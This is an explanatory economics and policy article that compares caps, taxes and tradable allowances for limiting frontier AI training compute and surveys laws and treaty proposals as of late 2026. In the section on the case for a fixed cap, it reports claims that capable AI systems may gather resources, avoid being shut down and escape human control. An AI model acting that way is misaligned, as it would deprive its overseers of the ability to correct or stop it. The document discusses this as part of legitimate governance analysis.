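# Prices versus quantities in capping frontier AI training compute

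## Ways to limit training compute: caps, taxes and tradable allowances

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. More of it generally makes a model more capable, and some researchers and politicians want governments to limit it because they think the most capable models could do very serious harm. A government (or a body that several governments set up by treaty) could cap the amount that developers may use, tax each unit, or issue a limited number of allowances that developers can trade. Economists call this choice "prices versus quantities", after a 1974 paper in which Martin Weitzman asked which works better when the regulator does not know how much cutting back will cost. Later economists applied the question mostly to pollution, so the theory of limiting compute draws heavily on the theory of limiting emissions.

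### What a limit would count

Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. It is the total number of operations, not the number per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares it to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Several laws set a threshold of 10^26 operations. At the A100's rated speed, a developer would need about 53,000 of these chips running for ten weeks to reach it.

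Developers also need data and algorithms, but these are easy to copy and hard to keep from anyone, whereas chips are physical objects. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes compute the most practical place to intervene. A large training run takes thousands of specialised chips in a data center that draws a lot of power, which is hard to hide. A supplier can refuse to sell chips, outsiders can count the operations, and a handful of firms dominate the key steps of chip production. The paper discusses policies that include changing the overall pace of AI progress and enforcing "compute caps" through physical limits on how chips connect to one another, though its authors disagree about which policies are desirable. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate a run's compute before it begins, so a regulator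 can act before the model exists.

Compute is only a rough proxy for danger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites researchers' estimates that better algorithms improve performance as much every nine months as doubling the compute budget would. At that pace, a limit fixed in FLOP would, after three years, permit performance that had originally required 16 times as much compute. Developers can also "distil" a large model by training a small one on its outputs, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and they advise against using it alone to decide which safety measures a developer must take. A cap or a tax would rely on compute more heavily than they recommend.

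Putting a price on each unit of compute would also make the accounting rules matter more. The EU's AI Act counts all the compute used to improve a model before its release, including fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and the generation of artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning usually added around 1% when they wrote. Leaving out 1% hardly matters for a threshold, but with a price on each unit, developers have a reason to shift work into whatever goes uncharged.

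### Per-run limits and aggregate caps

A per-run limit is the maximum compute that any single training run may use. An aggregate cap is the maximum compute that all covered runs together may use in a period, such as a year.

A per-run limit and an aggregate cap can have very different effects. If the per-run limit is 10^26 operations, ten developers could each do five runs of that size in a year, using 5 × 10^27 operations in total, without breaking the limit. Under an aggregate cap of 10^27 operations a year, one developer could buy the whole amount and use it for a single run ten times larger than the per-run limit would have allowed. A per-run limit is therefore more useful to a regulator that mainly fears one extremely capable model, and an aggregate cap to one that fears how fast the whole field is moving. A government could adopt both. Trading requires an aggregate cap, because a trade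 moves compute from one developer to another within a fixed total.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes something close to an aggregate limit. Each AI company would log all its chip use in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour), and an outside auditor would check the log. The company would then cut the share used to make its models more capable, from 66% to 20% in the paper's example, and use more of its chips to serve customers. This measure is broader than training compute because it includes experiments and data generation. The limit applies to a share of chip use, so a company that doubled its stock of chips could double its research compute and still comply.

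### Two developers under a quota, a tax and allowances

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, each have enough chips for four units of training compute next year. After paying for chips and power, Alder expects to make $100 million from its first unit, $80 million from its second, $60 million from its third and $40 million from its fourth. Birch has weaker products and expects to make $50 million, $30 million, $20 million and $10 million from its four units. Without a rule they would use all eight units, but the regulator wants them to use a combined four.

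It could allow each developer two units. Alder gives up its third and fourth units and loses $100 million, while Birch loses $30 million. This fixed quota meets the target at a total cost of $130 million, which is more than necessary because Birch uses its second unit, worth $30 million, while Alder leaves a unit worth $60 million idle.

A compute tax of $45 million a unit does better. Each developer uses only the units that are worth more to it than the tax, so Alder uses three and Birch one. The total is again four, but the value lost is now $100 million. (The developers also pay $180 million in tax. That money passes to the government and isn't lost to society.)

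The regulator could instead give each developer two allowances, each permitting one unit of compute, and let them trade. Birch gains more by selling its second allowance than by using it, and Alder wants to buy it. The price settles somewhere between $40 million and $50 million, say $45 million, because below that range Alder would want a fourth unit too, and above it Birch would rather sell both of its allowances. With only two traders, the price would actually depend on bargaining, but the example stands in for a market with many. Alder ends up with three units and Birch with one, as under the tax. If the regulator auctions the allowances instead of giving them away, it also collects the same $180 million.

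This match between taxes and permits is general. According to Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, Pigou popularised the idea of a charge on pollution in 1920, Dales proposed tradable permits in 1968, and Montgomery proved the two formally equivalent in 1972. For every tax, there is a number of permits that would trade at a price equal to the tax, and for every number of permits, there is a tax that would give the same result. This equivalence assumes that the regulator knows everything it needs to know.

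The regulator should choose four units, rather than five or three, because of how two quantities compare. The marginal cost of restraint is the value lost when developers forgo one more unit of training compute. It rises as the rule tightens, because developers drop their least valuable work first. Going from eight units to seven costs Birch $10 million, while going from four to three would cost it $50 million. Marginal damage is the expected harm from one more unit of training compute, meaning the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. If an extra unit brings a one-in-10,000 chance of an accident that would cost $450 billion, the marginal damage is $45 million. The regulator should keep tightening as long as the marginal damage exceeds the marginal cost of restraint, which in this example means stopping at four units.

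### What breaks the equivalence

The regulator has to choose its tax or its cap before it knows what restraint will cost. Alder and Birch have a fair idea of what their next models will earn. The regulator can only guess, and must then live with its choice until the next revision. (In his 2018 model of pollution control, Weitzman has in mind a period of perhaps five to ten years.)

If a new product makes every unit worth $30 million more than the regulator assumed, seven units are worth more than the $45 million tax, so developers use seven. Under the cap they still use four, but the allowance price rises to about $75 million. If every unit is instead worth $30 million less than assumed, developers use two units under the tax, while under the cap the price falls to about $15 million. The regulator can set the price with a tax or the quantity with a cap, but has to accept whatever the other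 turns out to be. As Weitzman showed in 1974, which mistake does more harm depends on whether marginal damage or the marginal cost of restraint changes more steeply with the amount of compute.

Regulators can also mix the two by limiting how far the allowance price may move:

- A **price floor** is a minimum allowance price. The regulator keeps it by withholding allowances from sale or buying some back, so that when restraint proves cheap, developers use less than the cap.
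- A **price ceiling**, or safety valve, is a price at which the regulator sells extra allowances. With an unlimited ceiling it sells as many as developers will buy, and they can exceed the cap without limit. With a reserve-backed ceiling it sells only a fixed reserve, after which the price may rise further.
- A **price collar** is a floor and a ceiling together. Between the two prices it works like an ordinary cap.

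The table follows Alder and Birch under each rule. The collar has a floor of $25 million and an unlimited ceiling of $65 million.

| Value of each unit, against the forecast | Tax of $45 million | Cap of four units | Cap of four units with a collar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million lower | 2 units | price about $15 million | 3 units at $25 million |
| As forecast | 4 units | price about $45 million | 4 units at about $45 million |
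| $30 million higher | 7 units | price about $75 million | 5 units at $65 million |
| $60 million higher | 8 units | price about $105 million | 8 units at $65 million |

The collar looks like a sensible compromise in the first three rows. In the last row, every unit is worth more than $65 million, so the regulator sells four extra allowances and the developers use all eight units, as they would with no rule. If the regulator had held only one extra allowance in reserve, the developers would have used five units and the price would have risen to about $95 million.

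### Where the law stands in late 2026

Governments already set compute thresholds in law, but these trigger duties rather than limit training. The first was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required companies to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on taking office. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer can rebut the presumption, as Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, and the Commission can change the threshold. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold case by case, according to Third Way's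 *What Are Frontier AI Models*.

The laws in California, New York and Illinois all use a threshold of 10^26 operations, and their strictest duties fall on developers with at least about $500 million in revenue. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says the three laws cover transparency, safety frameworks (a developer's published plan for handling severe risks) and incident reporting. New York opened its register of large developers in November 2026, with a deadline of January 1, according to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois law takes effect the same day, but its independent audit requirement does not start until January 2028. At the federal level, the June 2026 executive order set up only a voluntary scheme, under which companies can give the government early access to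 their models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

The thresholds are also becoming outdated. In October 2025, outside analysts thought that only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that by the end of November 2026 Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put the leading models at roughly 10^27. Under a disclosure rule, this growth means more paperwork for more companies, while a per-run limit at 10^26 would now forbid the leading models.

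As of early December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to cap training compute or tax it for safety. A developer that crosses an existing compute threshold takes on duties but may still train as large a model as it can afford. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists enacted and proposed taxes on data centers, chips, cloud computing, company revenue and much else, but none on training compute. These taxes are mostly meant to raise revenue and to make companies bear the costs they impose on others. One bill in Congress would tax tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that the money would go to housing, infrastructure and care work. Such a tax would fall mainly on the use of finished models, so it would do little to restrain training.

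There have been more proposals for real limits since the autumn, though most target AI research done by AI systems themselves. On November 18 California published a report, commissioned by its governor, that says the state should have the power to "cap" recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can train a stronger successor on its own. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*) think the state could pass a law like this early in 2027, perhaps limiting the share of compute that goes to research. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wants a legal "speed limit" on the same process (Parekh 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0*).

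An international cap looks further off. In September, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that America must stay ahead of China. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that even the executive who had proposed one conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might be out of reach. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments agreed later that month to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which commits them to talks but not to any limit.

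## Weitzman's comparison, worked through for compute

In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Weitzman argued that neither regulating by price nor regulating by quantity deserves a general preference. Economists in the early 1970s tended to prefer prices, often because they thought a regulator needs less information to set a price than to set a quantity, but Weitzman pointed out that finding the right price takes exactly the same information as finding the right quantity. The two methods produce different results when the regulator is wrong about the cost. Weitzman measured that difference with a short formula, which applies to training compute with little change.

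### Compute forgone as the good supplied

Weitzman wrote about goods that someone supplies, so to cover pollution he treated clean air as the good. For compute, the equivalent good is forgone compute, meaning training compute that developers could have used but didn't. The cost of supplying it is the value of the training they give up, and the benefit is the harm avoided.

Let q be the amount of compute forgone, and let q̂ be the amount the regulator would choose if it had to fix q before knowing the true cost. Near q̂, Weitzman treats both curves as straight lines:

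marginal cost of restraint = C′ + θ + c(q − q̂)

marginal benefit of restraint = B′ − b(q − q̂)

The marginal benefit of restraint equals the marginal damage from compute, since forgoing a unit avoids the harm it would have added. C′ and B′ are the marginal cost and marginal benefit that the regulator expects at q̂, and they are equal because q̂ is the regulator's best choice. The slope c is how much marginal cost rises with each further unit of restraint. The slope b is how much marginal benefit falls with each further unit, which is also how fast marginal damage rises as developers use more compute.

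The remaining symbol, θ, is the regulator's error about cost. If compute is worth more than the regulator expected, θ is positive and each unit of restraint costs θ more. θ averages zero, and its variance σ² (the average of its square) measures how uncertain the regulator is. Developers, unlike the regulator, know θ before they act.

### How developers respond to a fixed price

Under a cap, developers forgo q̂ whatever θ turns out to be. Under a compute tax of p per unit, each unit forgone saves them p, so they keep cutting until the next unit would cost them more than that. Setting the marginal cost equal to p and solving for q gives

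q = q̂ + (p − C′ − θ)/c

An extra dollar of tax brings 1/c more restraint whatever θ is. The best tax therefore equals the marginal benefit that the regulator expects at the resulting level of restraint, which happens when p = C′. The response then simplifies to

q = q̂ − θ/c

So restraint varies with the value of compute, as it did for Alder and Birch, and it varies widely when c is small. If one unit of restraint costs about as much as the next, even a small surprise in the value of compute makes developers cut far more or far less than the regulator intended.

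The best tax and the best cap produce the same restraint on average, so they differ only because of the swing of −θ/c. Newell and Pizer (1998), in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, separate the swing's gains from its losses.

The tax changes developers' costs by (C′ + θ)(−θ/c) + (c/2)(θ/c)². Averaging over θ removes the term in C′ and leaves −σ²/c + σ²/2c = −σ²/2c. The tax therefore saves developers σ²/2c on average, because they hold back more when restraint costs less.

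The swing also changes the harm avoided by B′(−θ/c) − (b/2)(θ/c)², which averages to a loss of bσ²/2c². If marginal damage rises with compute, exceeding the target in one year adds more harm than falling short by the same amount in another year avoids.

Subtracting the loss from the saving gives Weitzman's Δ, the comparative advantage of prices:

Δ = σ²/2c − bσ²/2c² = σ²(c − b)/2c²

The sign of Δ depends only on the two slopes. If the marginal cost of restraint is steeper than marginal damage (c > b), Δ is positive and the best tax does better than the best cap. If marginal damage is steeper, Δ is negative and the cap does better. Greater uncertainty about cost increases the loss from choosing the wrong instrument but does not change which instrument is better.

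### A worked example

Let one unit be 1% of the frontier training compute that developers would use in a year without any rule. The regulator's best guess is that developers should forgo 40 units, where it expects marginal cost and marginal benefit both to be $100 million a unit. The slope of marginal cost is c = 1, so each further unit forgone costs $1 million more than the last. The regulator's estimate of marginal cost is equally likely to be $20 million a unit too high or too low, so the variance of its error, σ², is 400.

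It can cap compute at 60 units or tax it at $100 million a unit. The table shows how the tax's outcome differs from the cap's, in millions of dollars, when marginal damage is fairly flat (b = 0.25) and when it is steep (b = 4).

| | Compute worth $20 million a unit more than expected | Compute worth $20 million a unit less than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Units forgone under the cap | 40 | 40 |
| Units forgone under the tax | 20 | 60 |
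| Cost of restraint, tax against cap | 2,200 lower | 1,800 higher |
| Harm avoided, tax against cap, b = 0.25 | 2,050 less | 1,950 more |
| **Net effect of choosing the tax, b = 0.25** | **+150** | **+150** |
| Harm avoided, tax against cap, b = 4 | 2,800 less | 1,200 more |
| **Net effect of choosing the tax, b = 4** | **−600** | **−600** |

In both cases the tax saves an average of $200 million in costs, but it adds expected harm of $50 million if damage is flat and $800 million if it is steep. The tax is therefore better by $150 million with flat damage and worse by $600 million with steep damage. The formula gives the same figures: 400 × (1 − 0.25)/2 = 150, and 400 × (1 − 4)/2 = −600.

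Neither the tax nor the cap gets the amount exactly right. If b = 0.25, a regulator that knew the true cost would ask developers to forgo 24 units when compute is valuable and 56 when it isn't. The tax produces 20 and 60, which is close, while the cap stays at 40. If b = 4, the ideal amounts are 36 and 44, so the cap is off by 4 units in each case and the tax by 16. As Weitzman posed the problem, both instruments miss the best outcome, and the regulator should pick whichever comes closer.

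### Why uncertainty about damage drops out

The formula includes the regulator's uncertainty about cost but not about damage. This omission looks odd for AI, because people disagree far more about the danger than about the price of chips.

Developers respond to the tax and to their own costs, neither of which changes if their models do more harm than the regulator expected. Suppose that marginal damage is $30 million a unit higher than the regulator thought, while costs are as expected. Developers forgo 40 units under either the cap or the tax, so both rules are too lax by the same amount. *Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments* (Adar and Griffin, 1976) shows this with supply-and-demand diagrams, in which a mistake about damage produces the same triangle of lost value under a tax, a fixed standard and an auction of permits.

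If the cost also differs from what was expected, the tax makes developers forgo 20 units more or 20 units fewer than the cap. The unexpected damage adds $600 million to the value of that difference in one case and subtracts $600 million in the other. These amounts average to zero if both cases are equally likely.

This covers errors about the height of the marginal damage line. The regulator may also be unsure of its slope, and Weitzman extends the model to that case in a footnote, where only the average value of b matters. In the example, a regulator that gives the steep case a 20% chance and the flat case 80% has an average b of exactly 1, so the tax and the cap do equally well. If it thinks the steep case is more than 20% likely, it should choose the cap, even if it still thinks the flat case is more likely.

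Uncertainty about how strongly developers would respond to a tax makes the tax less attractive. If each extra $1 million of tax is equally likely to bring 0.5 or 1.5 units of restraint, instead of exactly one, the tax's disadvantage in the steep case grows from $600 million to $800 million. A regulator that has never taxed compute would have little evidence of how developers would respond.

### When cost and danger move together

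The cancelling works only if surprises about damage are unrelated to surprises about cost. Weitzman dealt with the other possibility in a footnote, which adds one term to the formula:

Δ = σ²(c − b)/2c² − σ_θη/c

Here η is the regulator's error about marginal damage, and σ_θη is its covariance with θ, the average product of the two errors. The covariance is positive when compute tends to be unusually dangerous in the same years that it is unusually valuable.

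In the flat case, suppose marginal damage is $10 million a unit higher than expected whenever compute is worth $20 million more, and $10 million lower whenever it is worth $20 million less. The covariance is then 200, and Δ falls from +150 to −50, because the tax lets developers use more compute in the years when it is valuable, which are now also the years when extra compute does the most harm. If the two errors had opposite signs, Δ would rise to +350.

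A damage surprise half as large as the cost surprise is enough to cancel the tax's entire $200 million cost saving. At that point the tax can't be better than the cap, however flat marginal damage is. The two surprises could plausibly move together. For example, a new training method that gets more capability from each operation could make compute both more profitable and more dangerous. But a method that made models more reliable could make them easier to sell and safer, which would favour a tax.

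Economists long neglected the footnote. Stavins (1996), in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, noted that for two decades they had generally treated uncertainty about benefits as irrelevant. Berreby, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Prices versus Quantities Revisited*, study a pollutant that accumulates and crosses borders, such as carbon dioxide. In their model, a lasting cost surprise shifts the cost and damage curves together, and these shifts matter as much as the slopes do to the ranking of prices and quantities.

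Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities: Robust Regulation*, studies a regulator that knows the range of possible costs and the average marginal benefit but nothing about how the two are related. If it wants the best result in the worst case, a fixed quantity is optimal, even when marginal damage is completely flat and the regulator could choose any payment schedule.

Suppose, in the example, that the marginal benefit of restraint averages $100 million a unit and doesn't depend on q. In the worst case for the tax, the benefit is $200 million a unit when compute is valuable and zero when it isn't. Developers then forgo only 20 units when restraint prevents harm, and 60 when it prevents none. The tax avoids $2 billion of expected harm, compared with $4 billion under the cap. Even after saving $200 million in costs, the tax is $1.8 billion worse.

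That strong result depends on the strong assumption that the regulator plans for the worst case regardless of how likely it is. Kang warns that the result describes only what such a regulator would choose. If that regulator knows that restraint tends to be most valuable when it is cheapest, the best policy in Kang's model is a fixed payment per unit of restraint, which works like a tax.

### Why a price can fail badly

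Some goods are worth a great deal up to a certain amount and very little beyond it. The graph of total benefit then has a sharp bend, or kink, and b is very large near it. Weitzman wrote that a planner facing an almost kinked benefit must avoid missing the target even slightly. His examples were pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming and a defence just strong enough to neutralise an opponent's attack.

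Weitzman's most vivid example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft flights. The government could order each airline and each branch of the military to provide a set number, but this would be inefficient because some could spare their aircraft much more cheaply than others. It could instead announce a price per flight, and the cheapest providers would come forward. But it wouldn't know how many flights it would get, and too few would be a disaster while extra ones would be useless. Weitzman thought the order was clearly better, despite its inefficiency. The same reasoning would apply to compute if there were a damage threshold, a level beyond which expected harm jumps, close to the regulator's target.

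In the example, a tax could gain at most $200 million over a cap, if marginal damage were perfectly flat, but its potential loss has no limit as b increases. Nearly flat marginal costs are also a problem for the tax, because developers then overreact to small surprises. The tax has a very large advantage only if both slopes are close to zero and c is still the larger. Weitzman concluded that prices can be a disastrous choice far more often than quantities can, and that planners who are unsure of the slopes will often prefer quantities because quantities are better at avoiding "very bad planning mistakes".

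I would read too much into this if the argument stopped there, so two qualifications belong beside it.

The maximum loss under a cap grows with the square of the regulator's possible error about costs, so doubling that error from $20 million to $40 million a unit would quadruple the maximum loss to $800 million. The loss under a tax has no maximum because the formula puts no limit on the slope b. A regulator can't use the formula to work out how likely a steep slope is.

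Very steep marginal costs make the choice matter less. If c were 10, the same surprise would move developers by only 2 units under the tax, so the two rules would produce almost the same amount of restraint. Weitzman thought the choice should then depend on considerations outside the model, such as politics or ease of enforcement.

### Many developers

So far the example has treated all developers as one. Suppose instead that ten developers of equal size each face an independent surprise of $20 million a unit, up or down. The regulator could set a fixed quota that makes each forgo 4 units. Under the $100 million tax, each would forgo either 2 or 6.

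These individual swings partly cancel, so total compute varies much less than before. Even with steep damage (b = 4), the expected extra harm under the tax falls from $800 million to $80 million. The cost saving stays at $200 million, so the tax is now $120 million better than fixed quotas. Weitzman showed that, in general, the case for a price is stronger when there are more producers and their costs move together less. If all ten developers had the same cost surprise at the same time, they would behave like one developer, and the tax would again be $600 million worse than quotas.

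Tradable allowances recover most of this advantage without letting the total vary. In the example, trading saves $180 million compared with fixed quotas, which makes it $60 million better than the tax. In a footnote, Weitzman called Dales's market in pollution rights an even better procedure than separate quotas. His 2018 paper explains that the original formula applies again with trading because all firms face one price, so the regulator can add their cost curves together and treat them as a single firm.

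The slope to compare with that of marginal damage is therefore the whole market's, as Williams (2002) shows in *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*. One unit is a much larger share of one developer's compute than of the industry's, so each developer's marginal cost rises by $10 million a unit while the market's rises by $1 million. A regulator that compared b = 4 with a single developer's slope of 10 would wrongly choose the tax.

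Williams also shows that tradable allowances always do better than fixed quotas if the units are perfect substitutes, meaning that the harm doesn't depend on who uses them. Otherwise fixed quotas can be better. If the harm from each developer's compute doesn't depend on how much the others use, tradable allowances are never the best of the three instruments. Carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but ten units of compute in one training run may be more dangerous than one unit in each of ten smaller runs. If so, a regulator has a reason to combine tradable allowances with a per-run limit.

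Kang's main model supports a similar conclusion. Users differ in how much harm they do per unit, and the regulator doesn't know whether those who want the most also do the most harm. The policy with the best worst-case outcome is a ceiling on each user's quantity, which doesn't affect users below it. If the regulator knows that those who want the most tend to do less harm per unit, the best policy is a uniform tax equal to the average harm.

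### The height and the slope of damage

The formula contains b, the slope of marginal damage, but not B′, its height, which determines how strict the rule should be. Suppose the regulator learns that every unit of compute does $50 million more harm than it had thought. In the flat case, it should now ask developers to forgo 80 units instead of 40, either by lowering the cap to 20 units or by raising the tax to $140 million. In the steep case, it should ask them to forgo 50, with a cap of 50 units or a tax of $110 million. The tax's advantage over the cap stays at +$150 million in the flat case and −$600 million in the steep one.

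Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill a great many people has a reason to want a very strict rule. But to choose between a tax and a cap, they also need a view on whether the danger rises sharply within the range over which compute use would vary under a tax, which is 40 to 80 units in the example.

If the danger is high enough at every level of compute, a tax and a cap have the same effect. In the example, no unit of compute is worth more than $180 million to developers, so a tax above that amount stops all frontier training, as a cap of zero would. Weitzman's formula applies only when the best policy is to restrict some training but not all of it.

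The height and slope of the marginal damage line can be linked. Newell and Pizer model greenhouse gases with a line that starts at zero and rises with the stock of gas in the atmosphere. Such a line can't be steep without also becoming high. They conclude that a government which wants only modest cuts is implicitly assuming the line is flat, and should therefore use a price. Under a wide range of assumptions, a price was better whenever the best cut was below about 40% of emissions, except in some cases where the existing stock was small or where costs and benefits diverged quickly. This argument applies to compute only if the danger from compute also builds gradually from zero. If marginal damage is low over a long range and then jumps, a regulator can consistently want a mild limit and still insist on a cap.

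### Where the formula stops applying

Weitzman assumed that uncertainty about cost is small enough for straight lines to describe both curves over the range that matters. In the example, the tax lets compute vary between 40% and 80% of what developers would otherwise use, which is a wide range for a local approximation. The steep damage line reaches zero when developers forgo 65 units. Beyond that point it becomes negative, which would mean that extra compute makes the world safer. The formula is most reliable for small adjustments around a target that is already about right.

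He also assumed that a surprise adds the same amount to the cost of every unit, but it may multiply the cost instead. If demand for AI doubled, the most valuable training runs would probably gain more in dollars than the marginal ones. Adar and Griffin work through this case and find that comparing the slopes is no longer enough, because the answer also depends on the probability distribution of the surprise.

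Weitzman compared only one fixed price with one fixed quantity, and he admitted there was no reason in principle to stop at those two. He chose them because they are simple and governments use them. According to Kang, Kaplow and Shavell later objected that a price schedule that varies with the quantity can do better than either. A price collar is another alternative to a single fixed price or quantity.

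Finally, the model allows only one decision between revisions. Weitzman noted that his comparison would be irrelevant if planners could adjust continually and producers responded at once. Less frequent revisions can also matter if developers can carry allowances from one period to the next. Pizer and Prest (2016), in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, find that in that case the advantage of one instrument over the other no longer depends on the relative slopes. According to the 2019 version of their paper, tradable quantities can achieve the ideal outcome if firms predict the revisions correctly and the government makes them in society's interest, because the expected future rule affects today's allowance price. If politics drives the revisions instead, a price can be better.

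The choice between a price and a quantity also depends on how long a surprise lasts. Parsons and Taschini (2011), in *The Role of Stocks & Shocks Concepts in the Debate Over Price vs. Quantity*, report that for greenhouse gases, temporary surprises about cost favour a price and permanent ones favour a quantity. For compute, a brief chip shortage would be a temporary surprise, and a lasting rise in the revenue AI models can generate would be a permanent one.

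## The case for a fixed cap

Weitzman thought a planner who needed a certain number of rescue flights should order that number, because falling short would be a disaster. Some people who expect a disaster from AI reason the same way about training compute. They would set a fixed limit and let nobody pay to exceed it.

Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI and Akash Wasil drafted a short treaty along these lines in 2023, and Miotti (2023) gave the reasons for it in *Taking control*. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a much looser limit in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025). The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks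 of advanced AI. It contains fifteen articles modelled on arms-control treaties and defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

| | Miotti and Wasil's treaty | *Keep the Future Human* | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of an existing model |
| Oversight begins at | 10^21 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
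| Who may change the ban | Member states review it every year; a future agency would adjust it | An international agency, in discussion with member states | A technical body, subject to a US and a Chinese veto |
| Exemptions | None in the treaty; *Taking control* exempts one international laboratory | None, though trial models that people discard don't count | Case by case, for uses such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests |

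All three limit individual training runs, so they set no fixed total of compute that developers could trade shares of. Aguirre counts the most compute toward the limit. He includes what was used to produce a model's training data and to train any larger model it learned from, so developers couldn't get around the limit through distillation. He would also limit a finished system to 10^20 operations per second.

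Developers could not pay to exceed these limits, but an agency could relax them given enough evidence of safety. Under the treaty, the agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Aguirre's agency could raise the limit if developers offered something like provable guarantees of safety. MIRI's conditions might include a research field that has been solving problems of AI control for years.

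### From an uncontrollable system to a fixed amount

These proposals argue mainly against voluntary commitments and racing, not against a compute tax. Their case against a tax has to be inferred from what they say about the danger, and it has three steps.

The case for a fixed cap begins with the claim that some amount of compute may produce a system nobody can control. Developers train a model rather than write its behaviour line by line, and they can't reliably explain why it acts as it does or give it the goals they choose. Aguirre adds that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and avoid being shut down. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. In the draft agreement, Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt.

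The second step is that the loss would be permanent. People who had lost control to a superintelligence could not later tighten the rules. A regulator that allows too much carbon dioxide this year can demand deeper cuts next year, but no later cut in compute would make up for one training run that went wrong. Even a less extreme mistake is hard to reverse, because anyone with a copy of a model can keep using it. Scher and colleagues note that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 operations and had openly released many of them. The draft agreement forbids large amounts of further training on these models but doesn't try to recall them.

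Waiting is easier to undo than the harm an unsafe system could cause. Aguirre accepts that slower progress on disease is "a real cost", but thinks almost everyone could still benefit from a powerful system that arrived later and was safe.

Third, no fee could compensate for human extinction, since nobody would be left to receive it. On this view, governments must therefore fix the amount of compute itself.

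The third step is weaker than it looks, because a tax doesn't have to compensate anyone. Its purpose is to stop runs that aren't worth their risk. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, a run with a one-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone does $80 trillion of expected harm. No developer could pay a tax that large, so it would stop the run as surely as a ban. Irreversibility is a strong reason for caution, but it doesn't settle the choice between a cap and a tax, because the harm from setting a cap too loose is as permanent as the harm from setting a tax too low.

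The argument depends mainly on a strong version of its first premise. Expected harm must jump at some level of compute, and developers might reach that level under a tax. A regulator that slightly misjudges what developers will pay could then allow a catastrophe, which is the danger Weitzman saw in a nearly kinked benefit. If each extra unit of compute added about the same risk, a high enough tax would still work, even if the possible loss were just as terrible and permanent.

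Aguirre's plan fits this reading. Below the cap, he relies on licensing and on strict liability, which makes developers pay for the harm they cause, much as a tax would. He reserves the hard limit for runaway superintelligence. But proponents of these caps also say that nobody knows where the dangerous level is. If the jump in harm might come anywhere between 10^24 and 10^28 operations, a regulator who has to plan for all the possibilities faces an expected harm that rises more gradually with compute.

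### A limit that inspectors can check

The practical arguments for a cap hold even if danger doesn't jump at a particular level of compute. Aguirre's chapter *How to not build AGI* says limits should be hard and as unambiguous as possible, so that governments can verify and enforce them. Inspectors enforcing a per-run limit have to check whether each large run exceeds it, whereas a tax collector needs a running total of all training compute.

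MIRI's draft requires any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take about a week to do 10^22 operations and two years to do 10^24, so a smaller cluster could hardly break the ban even if nobody monitored it.

If 1,000 clusters of 16 chips ran unnoticed for a year, each would do about 5 × 10^23 operations, and none would have broken the cap as long as their owners didn't link them together. But a tax office would have missed 5 × 10^26 operations, 500 times the largest run that MIRI would allow.

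An aggregate cap would miss them too. This is therefore an argument for per-run limits, not for quantities over prices in general. Even a per-run limit requires someone to count a run's operations and check that the developer hasn't split one large run into several small ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that chips can't yet meter their own use, or prove what training they did, reliably enough for a treaty. MIRI would use human inspectors instead. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve on site every run above 10^22 operations, after seeing its code and data. Aguirre expects to need the cooperation of only a handful of large companies, because so few firms make the chips.

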